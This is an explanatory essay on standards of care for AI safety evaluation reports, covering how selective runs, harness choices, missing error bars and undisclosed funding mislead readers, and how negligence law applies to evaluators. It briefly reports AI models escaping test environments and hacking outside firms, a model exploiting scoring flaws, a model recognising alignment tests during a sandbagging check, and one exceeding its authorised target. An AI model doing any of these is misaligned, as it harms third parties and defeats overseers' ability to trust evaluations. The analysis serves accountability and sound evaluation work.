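# Professional Standards of Care for AI Safety Evaluation Reports, Including Misleading Omissions

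## Who evaluates AI systems and what a standard of care is

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, to judge whether it is safe enough for some use. The tester usually gives the system a set of questions or scenarios and studies the responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some tests look for dangerous skills such as hacking, some look for bad conduct such as lying, and some examine a company's safety procedures rather than its models. The written result, called an evaluation report, may be a long technical paper or a few paragraphs in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

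A standard of care is the level of skill and diligence against which a court or professional body judges someone's work. Surgeons and accountants have well-developed standards, but people who evaluate AI systems need no licence, and no professional body can bar them from practising. Yet developers rely on their reports to decide whether to release a model, and investors, insurers and regulators read them too. In late September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Whether anyone can hold evaluators to a standard depends partly on who they are and what they write.

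### Who tests, who pays and who reads

Developers' own teams have the best access to a model, including its training data and internals. They also have more resources. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and tools. But developers' teams are evaluating their own company's work. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treats self-assessment as a good starting point but probably not enough, since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

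Developers also bring in outside assessors, often under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, that payment does not depend on the results, and that the company reviews and approves what assessors publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is among the assessors that avoid taking developers' money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, although it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which developers measure the use of a model.

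Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorted its outside evaluators into levels in October 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers got laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information from what they publish. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to examine it from the inside, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has significant other business with a developer should evaluate it.

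Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and say its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with substantially less. The institutes' results often don't reach the public. In the United States, the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies over a framework for testing models before release. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, it sued because the government has disclosed almost nothing about who takes part or on what terms. Institutes also test models jointly, which makes it less clear whose report it is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced the roles in one joint exercise from July 2025. Kenya's institute wrote new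 tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

Academics and nonprofits build most public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can apply to a model. Often one person designs the test and another runs it. Philanthropy funds much of this work. Epoch AI, which makes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, lists $22.7 million of general support from one donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 (*our funding*). Smaller groups depend on the companies whose models they test. Adan and colleagues cite Uhura, a benchmark for African languages, whose designers tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI.

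The last group of evaluators is auditors who carry out audits required by law, such as those New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. In principle, an audit differs from other evaluations because it has stated criteria to check against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one. Aviation auditors, by contrast, are outsiders who follow a traceable process to check compliance with a published standard.

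Many readers learn about an outside evaluator's work only from the developer's system card. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside testers without naming them. This matters for any standard of care because a misled reader needs to know who is responsible. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a common reporting format in which every report names its evaluator and makes clear who is accountable for its claims.

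### What goes into a report

In a hypothetical case, a developer about to release a model hires a testing firm to find out whether the model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The firm builds 20 simulated networks and tests the model on each, and the model fails every time. The firm's report concludes that the model cannot carry out network intrusions unaided.

Someone has to decide exactly what an evaluation tests. "Break into a network" could refer to a small office with old software or to a bank, and the firm must also decide what kind of attacker to consider. Brundage and colleagues note that companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive accounts of the threats they are testing for. Sometimes the evidence also concerns a slightly different question from the one in the report. To assess how much its models would help a novice in biology, OpenAI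 relied partly on experts, who tried the models and judged how useful a novice would find the help. This method is reasonable, but it measures expert opinion about novices rather than how much the models actually help them.

Evaluations also differ in the system they test. The firm may have an early version of the model or the one customers will get, and it may test with safety filters on or off. OpenAI says it had cyber and biology testers do both. The firm may not know which version it is testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the tester.

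The next choices concern elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability, and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Both can greatly change a result. Suppose the model in the example has a 10% chance of breaking into each network on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt at each of the 20 networks, the firm has about one chance in eight of seeing no success (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With ten attempts at each, the same model's chance of at least one success per network is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the firm should expect it to get into 13 of the 20. The number of attempts depends on the tester's judgement of how many are enough and on the time available. Brundage and colleagues say that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get days.

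Scoring requires some judgment. For example, evaluators must decide whether a model that steals a password but fails to use it has committed a break-in. Many evaluators now use another AI model to do the scoring, which introduces its own errors. Adan and colleagues note that in the joint exercise of July 2025, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

A careful report also states its uncertainty. The true success rate can still be above zero after zero successes in 20 attempts. The highest rate that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the p for which (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, or about 14%, one attack in seven. This figure accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 20 simulated networks resemble the real ones that people care about, which no formula can establish. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures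 what it is said to measure.

Finally, someone draws a conclusion from the score. "No successes in 20 single attempts" is a test result. "The model cannot carry out intrusions" is a broader claim about the model's abilities, and "the model is safe to release" also depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit, and that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results generalize much beyond the settings tested. This last step probably leaves the most room for carelessness, because readers who cannot follow the rest of the report start with the conclusion.

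### Negligence in four parts

Negligence is the branch of law that most directly concerns careless work. In common-law systems such as those of England, most of Canada and the US states, someone who sues for negligence must prove four things. Suppose a hospital group reads the testing firm's report and connects the model to its systems. The model then breaks into a supplier's network, and the hospital group has to pay for the damage.

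*Duty.* The testing firm must have owed the hospital group a legal obligation to take reasonable care. The firm contracted with the developer and may never have heard of the hospital group. Courts limit who may sue over a careless statement, and duty may well be the hardest part of a claim against an evaluator to prove.

The firm must have *breached* its duty, meaning that it fell below the standard of care. A wrong conclusion does not prove this by itself, because careful people are sometimes wrong. The court compares what the firm did with what a reasonably careful evaluator would have done given the knowledge available at the time.

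*Causation.* The carelessness must have caused the loss. If the hospital group would have bought the model whatever the report concluded, or if nobody there read it, the claim fails however careless the testing was.

A negligence claim requires *loss*, meaning damage of a kind that the law compensates, so a careless report that harms nobody gives rise to no claim. Much of the harm from a bad evaluation report would be purely financial, and courts are more reluctant to compensate for that than for injury or damaged property.

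### Error, misleading accuracy and fraud

A report can mislead its reader in several ways, some much more blameworthy than others. For example, a testing firm might do sound work and check its harness thoroughly, but still reach a false conclusion because the developer's servers had swapped in a weaker model and the firm had no way to notice. This is an honest error, and the firm is not liable for it in negligence.

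Now suppose a wrong setting blocked the model's network scanner, so no attack could have succeeded, and nobody at the firm opened the logs or tested the model on a network it was sure to break into. The conclusion is just as false, but this time the error is careless, because a reasonably careful tester would have caught the fault.

A report can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the firm runs the test with one attempt per network and gets no successes, then runs it with ten attempts per network and gets 13, but publishes only the first result. Lawyers call this a half-truth. The firm might have left out the second result thoughtlessly, perhaps because it regarded the longer run as a side experiment, or on purpose, so the label alone does not settle how much blame the firm deserves.

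In common-law systems, fraud generally requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and who means others to act on it. The firm commits fraud if it knows that the scanner was blocked and writes that the model had a full set of tools. A deliberate half-truth can also be fraud. The developer may also commit fraud, with the evaluator among those it deceives. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, but that the public tends to believe an audit rules it out. They sketch a level of AI audit that could rule out serious deception by the company, but say it isn't yet feasible.

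In a real case from 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got out of test environments set up by Irregular, an Israeli security firm, and some broke into outside organisations' systems. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. That explanation doesn't settle whether the error was honest or careless, which would depend on what checks a reasonable tester would have made before starting. The fault lay in how Irregular ran the tests rather than in anything it reported, so a claim by those organisations would look quite different from the hospital group's.

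### Where the obligations come from

Negligence and fraud belong to tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Tort law applies to AI without any special rule. Elizabeth Och of the law firm Hogan Lovells writes that, without a comprehensive federal statute, people who sue over AI in the United States increasingly plead negligence because it is flexible and courts know it well. But the standard of care becomes clear only after something has gone wrong and a judge has ruled.

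Legislators can set duties in advance by statute, but so far they have mainly done so for developers and users of AI. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Act does not require outside audits for all AI systems, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that basic conditions for auditors' independence, such as disclosure of conflicts of interest, are lacking. Complying with a statute also does not guarantee a good audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies in which audits could satisfy New York City's hiring law and still assess bias incompletely.

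Professional discipline works differently again. A medical board or an accountancy regulator can suspend a member for bad work even if nobody lost a penny by it. AI evaluators have no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues propose one, on the model of the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, but it remains a proposal. (Contracts add a further set of duties, though mostly between the parties who signed them.)

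No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI evaluator is liable for a report. Searches in late 2026 of news, web pages and research preprints found no such decision in any country, but they did not cover case-law databases and could have missed a minor ruling.

The AI cases that have reached court concern developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let a mother's claim over her son's suicide proceed against the makers of a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, by Loughran and Jones, describes this as the first major product-liability decision on AI. In September 2026, a safety group sued OpenAI in California after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The case involves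 an evaluation, but the complaint is about what the agents did, not anything an evaluator wrote. US investors are also suing companies over what they told investors about AI. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) gives one count of 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025.

The nearest comparison comes from accounting. PwC audited the 2016 and 2017 accounts of Bloom Energy, a maker of fuel-cell servers, and gave its opinion that they were fairly presented. Bloom sold shares to the public in 2018, and shareholders later sued PwC under the Securities Act of 1933. In November 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim. According to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Independent Accountants Are Not Strictly Liable* (2025), the court held that accountants are not liable, without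 proof of fault, for the information in a company's financial statements. The ruling interprets a US statute on share offerings and does not bind anyone who tests AI. But PwC was in much the same position as an evaluator whose findings appear in a system card, because it gave an opinion on a company's account of itself and strangers then invested.

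## How omission, selection and framing mislead readers of evaluation reports

An evaluator can mislead readers without writing a false sentence. The simplest way is to publish the convenient result and leave out the rest, as the testing firm did in the example above. An evaluator can also test a model with poor tools, omit the error bars, not disclose who paid for the evaluation, or draw a conclusion that the test can't support. Honest people do most of these things too when they are short of time, so a reader often can't tell from the report alone whether the evaluator meant to deceive.

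The best-documented cases come from benchmarks of general ability, where developers want high scores. In a test for dangerous skills, a developer that hopes to release its model would prefer a low score. The same methods can produce one, since the developer can pick the lowest of ten results instead of the highest.

### Choosing among runs

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that succeeds at a certain dangerous task at least 18% of the time. Its new model has a true success rate of 20%, so the developer ought to hold it back. But nobody knows the true rate, so the evaluator estimates it from 400 attempts. The estimate will vary by chance each time the evaluation is run. The usual measure of this variation, the standard error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

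The threshold is 2 points, or one standard error, below the true rate. Results from this many attempts roughly follow a bell curve, so about 16% of runs will fall more than one standard error below the true rate. An evaluator who does one run and publishes it will therefore wrongly clear the model about one time in six.

Now suppose the evaluator does ten independent runs. Each has about an 84% chance of landing above the threshold, so the chance that all ten do is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, at least one run falls below the threshold, and the evaluator has a passing result to publish. With only four runs, the chance of getting a passing result is still about 50%. The lowest success rate among the ten runs will be about 17% on average. A report of that run alone would be accurate, since the model did succeed in 17% of 400 attempts.

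Pooling all ten runs gives 4,000 attempts and a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a pooled result would fall below 18% less than once in a thousand times. So the reader sees only evidence that the model is under the threshold, even though the evaluator has excellent evidence that it is over.

None of this requires bad intent. An evaluator who gets 21% might suspect a fault in the harness, find something to fix and rerun the test, but accept 17% without a second look. An evaluator who reruns the test until it passes will need about six runs on average, and could have a decent reason for each one. Publishing an error bar helps a bit, because 17%, give or take 4 points, doesn't rule out 18%. But the error bar is valid only if the evaluator didn't choose the run for its result, so readers also need to know how many runs there were and why the evaluator reported this one.

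Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. The researchers gathered data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also looked for unreleased models that providers were testing under false names. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Providers could test many variants and release only the best, and nobody had to publish the other scores.

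The researchers tried this on the site themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It pointed out that the error bars on the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote.

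The point about overlapping error bars doesn't answer the criticism. The gap between identical models was noise, but a provider that can choose its best score still benefits from the noise. The argument about new votes is better, because a lucky score on Chatbot Arena should drift back towards the model's true score as votes come in, whereas a published report doesn't change.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect, partly because they measured different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal of the paper, describes simulations with identical submissions, which measure only the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality, so some of the gain came from finding a better model, which LMArena considers a good use of testing. Singh and colleagues also give two figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from ten variants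 in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, so relying on either would be unwise.

Was this concealment? Providers did keep scores from the public, but the site's rules let them. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped over exactly this point, that vendors could pick the best score and leave the others unpublished. LMArena has since promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, if the provider tested more than ten variants at once. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, as they disclose.)

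A separate accusation about Llama 4 comes closer to proven concealment. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. His statement is an admission by a senior insider, though not a finding by anyone who examined the records.

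### Weak elicitation and mismatched harnesses

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls weak elicitation a measurement failure when it could have been avoided. It cites a cyber test in which the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and didn't report the budget could have published an accurate score and still badly misled readers about what the model could do.

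Raw scores can also be too high. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The harness caused a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long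 conversations, so the company argued that its settings were closer to real use. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but the argument is reasonable. If the games had tested a dangerous skill, a report using only the official harness would have understated what customers could get from the model by a factor of about three.

OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The foundation behind the benchmark had tested it with both harnesses, and gave the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

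| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. ARC Prize explained that the first is for comparing models and the second is for seeing how well a model does with those features. It published both and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI).

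OpenAI presented the result differently, opening its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, with the claim that the model saturates the benchmark at 99.9%. A table further down puts that figure beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but much smaller than the one shown in the table.

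TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair without the caveat, so the table evidently misled some professional readers. It also concluded that OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, since any developer can use the same settings. That seems right, because OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness and ARC Prize published the lower score the same day. The fault was in placing two figures side by side that aren't comparable, with the explanation in a footnote about only one of them.

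ARC Prize was also a little imprecise. The summary at the top of its post states that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the post mentions only further down that this result was with the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's launch page quotes an ARC Prize official making the same claim, without mentioning the harness.

### Missing error bars and baselines

Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra launch page and found that several scores had changed within hours. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes false claims, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. On a mathematics benchmark, the score of a rival Anthropic model fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Some of the changes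 helped its competitors, including two Anthropic models whose scores rose on a healthcare benchmark.

Noise could explain the change in the hallucination rate if the test was small. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by 2.2 points by chance on a benchmark of 200 questions. They almost certainly couldn't on one of 5,000, so a difference that large would mean someone had changed the model, the settings or the scoring. According to Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who spoke to Forlini, readers couldn't tell whether noise was the cause because the system card didn't give the number of questions. OpenAI changed published results without telling readers what had changed, which is poor reporting, though nothing in the episode proves that it was hiding anything.

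A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high reasoning effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the higher score. This is selection among runs, but it is much less troubling because OpenAI disclosed on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". In this case, the choice raised the score by only 1.3 points.

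A model that scores zero may still be able to do the task. The testing firm's result of no successes in 20 attempts was consistent with a true success rate as high as about 14%. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 50 attempts, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying has a better-than-even chance of success within 12 attempts. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success.

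The same calculation applies to good behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is too large to be luck if the test had even a few dozen attempts. But readers need the number of attempts to estimate how often Astra might still do it.

Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% look low. But OpenAI estimated from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because the scoring penalises wasted moves. Compared with that, 38.3% looks fairly close to human performance. Both baselines can be accurate, so a writer who gives only one strongly influences how readers judge the model.

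### Conclusions stronger than the test

Evaluators might also describe a result fairly and then claim too much for it, as the testing firm did when it concluded from 20 failures that the model cannot carry out intrusions. OpenAI's playbook recommends that when a score is still rising as the budget increases, evaluators describe it as performance at that budget, not as a limit on what the model can do.

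Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised an alignment test. The correct answers are still reassuring, but less so, because a model that suspects a test might behave differently elsewhere. Apollo reported both findings. If it had left out the second, every statement in the report would still have been true, but readers could have concluded from the correct answers alone that the model doesn't deliberately underperform.

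### Undisclosed funding and access

Evaluators can also leave out facts about themselves. The best-known case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, leading models scored below 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated the benchmark's paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who had worked on the problems didn't know about the funding.

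Epoch AI then set out the facts in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside as a private check. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Epoch acknowledged, however, that the agreement had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

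By its own account, Epoch deliberately withheld this information under a contract while the benchmark was making its reputation. But there is no proof that the secrecy hid a false score. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The forum user bruce collected the replies, including one from OpenAI's side saying that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the 25% score was legitimate, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

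*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who said that OpenAI had deliberately structured its presentation of o3 to make it seem closer to AGI than it was. Commenters on the contractor's post pointed out that a developer that holds the answers can test many experimental models against them and keep whatever works, without ever training on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but many readers in December had no reason to consider the possibility because they believed that only Epoch had the answers.

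Epoch's apology also had a smaller flaw. Besiroglu wrote that a set of problems unseen by OpenAI "enables us to independently verify" what models can do, but Glazer wrote at around the same time that Epoch was still developing that set. Anyone who read only the apology would have thought the check was already available.

### How complete published reports are

Competitors, contractors or journalists uncovered these cases by investigating. A few researchers have tried to measure more systematically what developers leave out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the hosting site Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The sample included many kinds and sizes of model, so it may not reflect the largest developers' system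 cards, which tend to be much longer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a checklist of what a developer should report about its tests for chemical and biological dangers, including which threat each test is relevant to and how the evaluators built and scored it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with this checklist to find where developers could noticeably improve readers' understanding. The sample is tiny, and the developers wrote those reports before the checklist existed, so any gaps can't count as breaches of an agreed standard.

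Some omissions are justified. For example, a full account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. A developer that withholds the test questions for this reason can still say so and give the number of attempts.

A complete report can also describe a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a system for summarising published results that scores how completely people document their evaluations. It warns that developers might present a high score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score measures only the documentation. The score also can't cover information that exists only in internal records, such as the other nine runs in the ten-run example. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that public information about AI models rarely lets outsiders work out whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

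## To whom an evaluator owes a duty of care

Whether an evaluator owes someone a duty of care depends on who is suing and what harm they suffered. The client has the easiest claim. Other readers who lost money have a harder one, and courts have spent about a century trying to limit how many of them can sue. People who were physically injured can have a stronger claim than an investor who studied the report closely, even if they had never heard of it.

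The law in this section is in force, but courts developed most of it for accountants, banks and product testers, so applying it to AI evaluators still requires reasoning by analogy.

### The client

In the running example, a developer hired the testing firm. If the developer released the model because of the report and then had to withdraw it, the developer could sue the firm for breach of contract and usually for negligence. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a case about accountants, the California Supreme Court defined the client as whoever contracts for or engages the audit. An evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR, might therefore still have a client.

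Legal claims by clients probably won't do much to discipline evaluators, though. The contract can cap what the evaluator has to pay. The developer usually knows its model better than the evaluator does, so it may struggle to prove that the report misled it. And a developer that wanted a reassuring report has little reason to complain about it, at least until something goes wrong.

### Readers who lose money

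New York's highest court decided the leading American case, *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, in 1931. The accounting firm Touche had audited a company that needed to borrow money, and gave it 32 copies of the audit opinion, knowing that the company would show them to outsiders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A lender relied on the opinion and lent the company $165,000. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Touche owed the lender no duty in negligence, because one slip could otherwise make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He still let the lender pursue a claim for fraud.

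The same court had reached the opposite result in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), where a seller of beans asked a public weigher to certify their weight to the buyer. The certificate was wrong, and the court held the weigher liable. Cardozo distinguished the cases on the ground that the whole purpose of the weighing was to inform this buyer, whereas Touche's client might have shown the audit to anyone. New York later required a non-client suing an accountant to show that the accountant knew of a particular purpose for the report, that a known party intended to rely on the report for that purpose, and that the accountant's conduct linked the accountant to that party.

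Most US states use a somewhat broader rule from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. Under this rule, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in business is liable for their financial losses only if two conditions are met. The claimant must belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to inform, or that the supplier knew its client meant to inform. The loss must also come from the transaction that the information was meant to influence, or one much like it. For example, an auditor who knows that a client wants the audit to obtain a $50,000 loan can be liable to the lender, even if nobody has named the lender yet. An auditor who does a routine annual audit isn't liable to a bank that later relies on it, even though auditors know that banks often do this.

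California adopted this rule in *Bily*. The accounting firm Arthur Young had approved the 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, which showed a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert thought Osborne had lost more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling Osborne's board about weaknesses in the company's controls, but his superiors didn't tell the board. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, but found Arthur Young professionally negligent and awarded about $4.3 million.

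The California Supreme Court reversed the award and held that only the client can sue for general negligence in an audit. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation, but only if they meet the conditions of section 552. The court gave three main reasons. First, an auditor's liability could be far out of proportion to its fault, because the client prepares the accounts and is often bankrupt by the time anyone sues. Second, investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit or negotiating better terms. Third, the court doubted that wider liability would improve audits, and thought it could make them more expensive and harder to get.

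The second reason applies less well to AI. A large bank can commission its own tests of a model, but a small business usually can't, and even a well-funded outsider may not get the necessary access. The first reason is also weaker when the developer is still solvent, though the claimant would then probably sue the developer.

A few states have let any reader sue if their reliance was foreseeable. *Liability of Accountants for Negligent Auditing* (Feinman, 2003) found that even among states that use section 552, results ranged from nearly as strict as New York's to nearly as generous as a foreseeability rule. So the same evaluator could owe a duty to a reader in one state but not in another.

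English law is similar to section 552. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked about a customer's finances, and the customer's bank gave a favourable reference. The customer failed and the agency lost money. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

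*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited auditors' duty of care. Caparo bought shares in a company whose auditors had approved accounts showing a profit, and then took the company over. It claimed that the company had actually made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise management together, not to help anyone choose investments.

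Under these rules, the hospital group that read the testing firm's report and bought the model would have to prove different things:

| Rule | What the hospital group would need to show |
|---|---|
| New York | The firm knew that this hospital group would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and did something that showed it understood this |
| Section 552, including California | The firm knew that the report would go to the hospital group, or to a limited group of buyers including it, to guide this kind of purchase |
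| Foreseeability, in a few states | The firm should have expected buyers like the hospital group to receive the report and rely on it |
| England | The firm knew that the report would reach the hospital group, or an identifiable class of buyers, for this kind of purchase, and that they would probably rely on it without checking for themselves |

If the developer posts the report on its website, the hospital group's claim will probably fail under every rule but the third. An evaluator therefore takes on less legal risk by writing for the public than by writing for one named buyer, which is an odd incentive because a public report can mislead many more people.

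Evaluators often clearly mean to influence a regulator with their reports, but the regulator rarely loses money itself. Section 552 addresses this problem in a separate provision, under which someone with a public duty to supply information can be liable to the class of people whom that duty protects. A statute that required evaluators to report to a regulator could give members of the public a claim, depending on its wording. But today's AI statutes mostly put their duties on developers.

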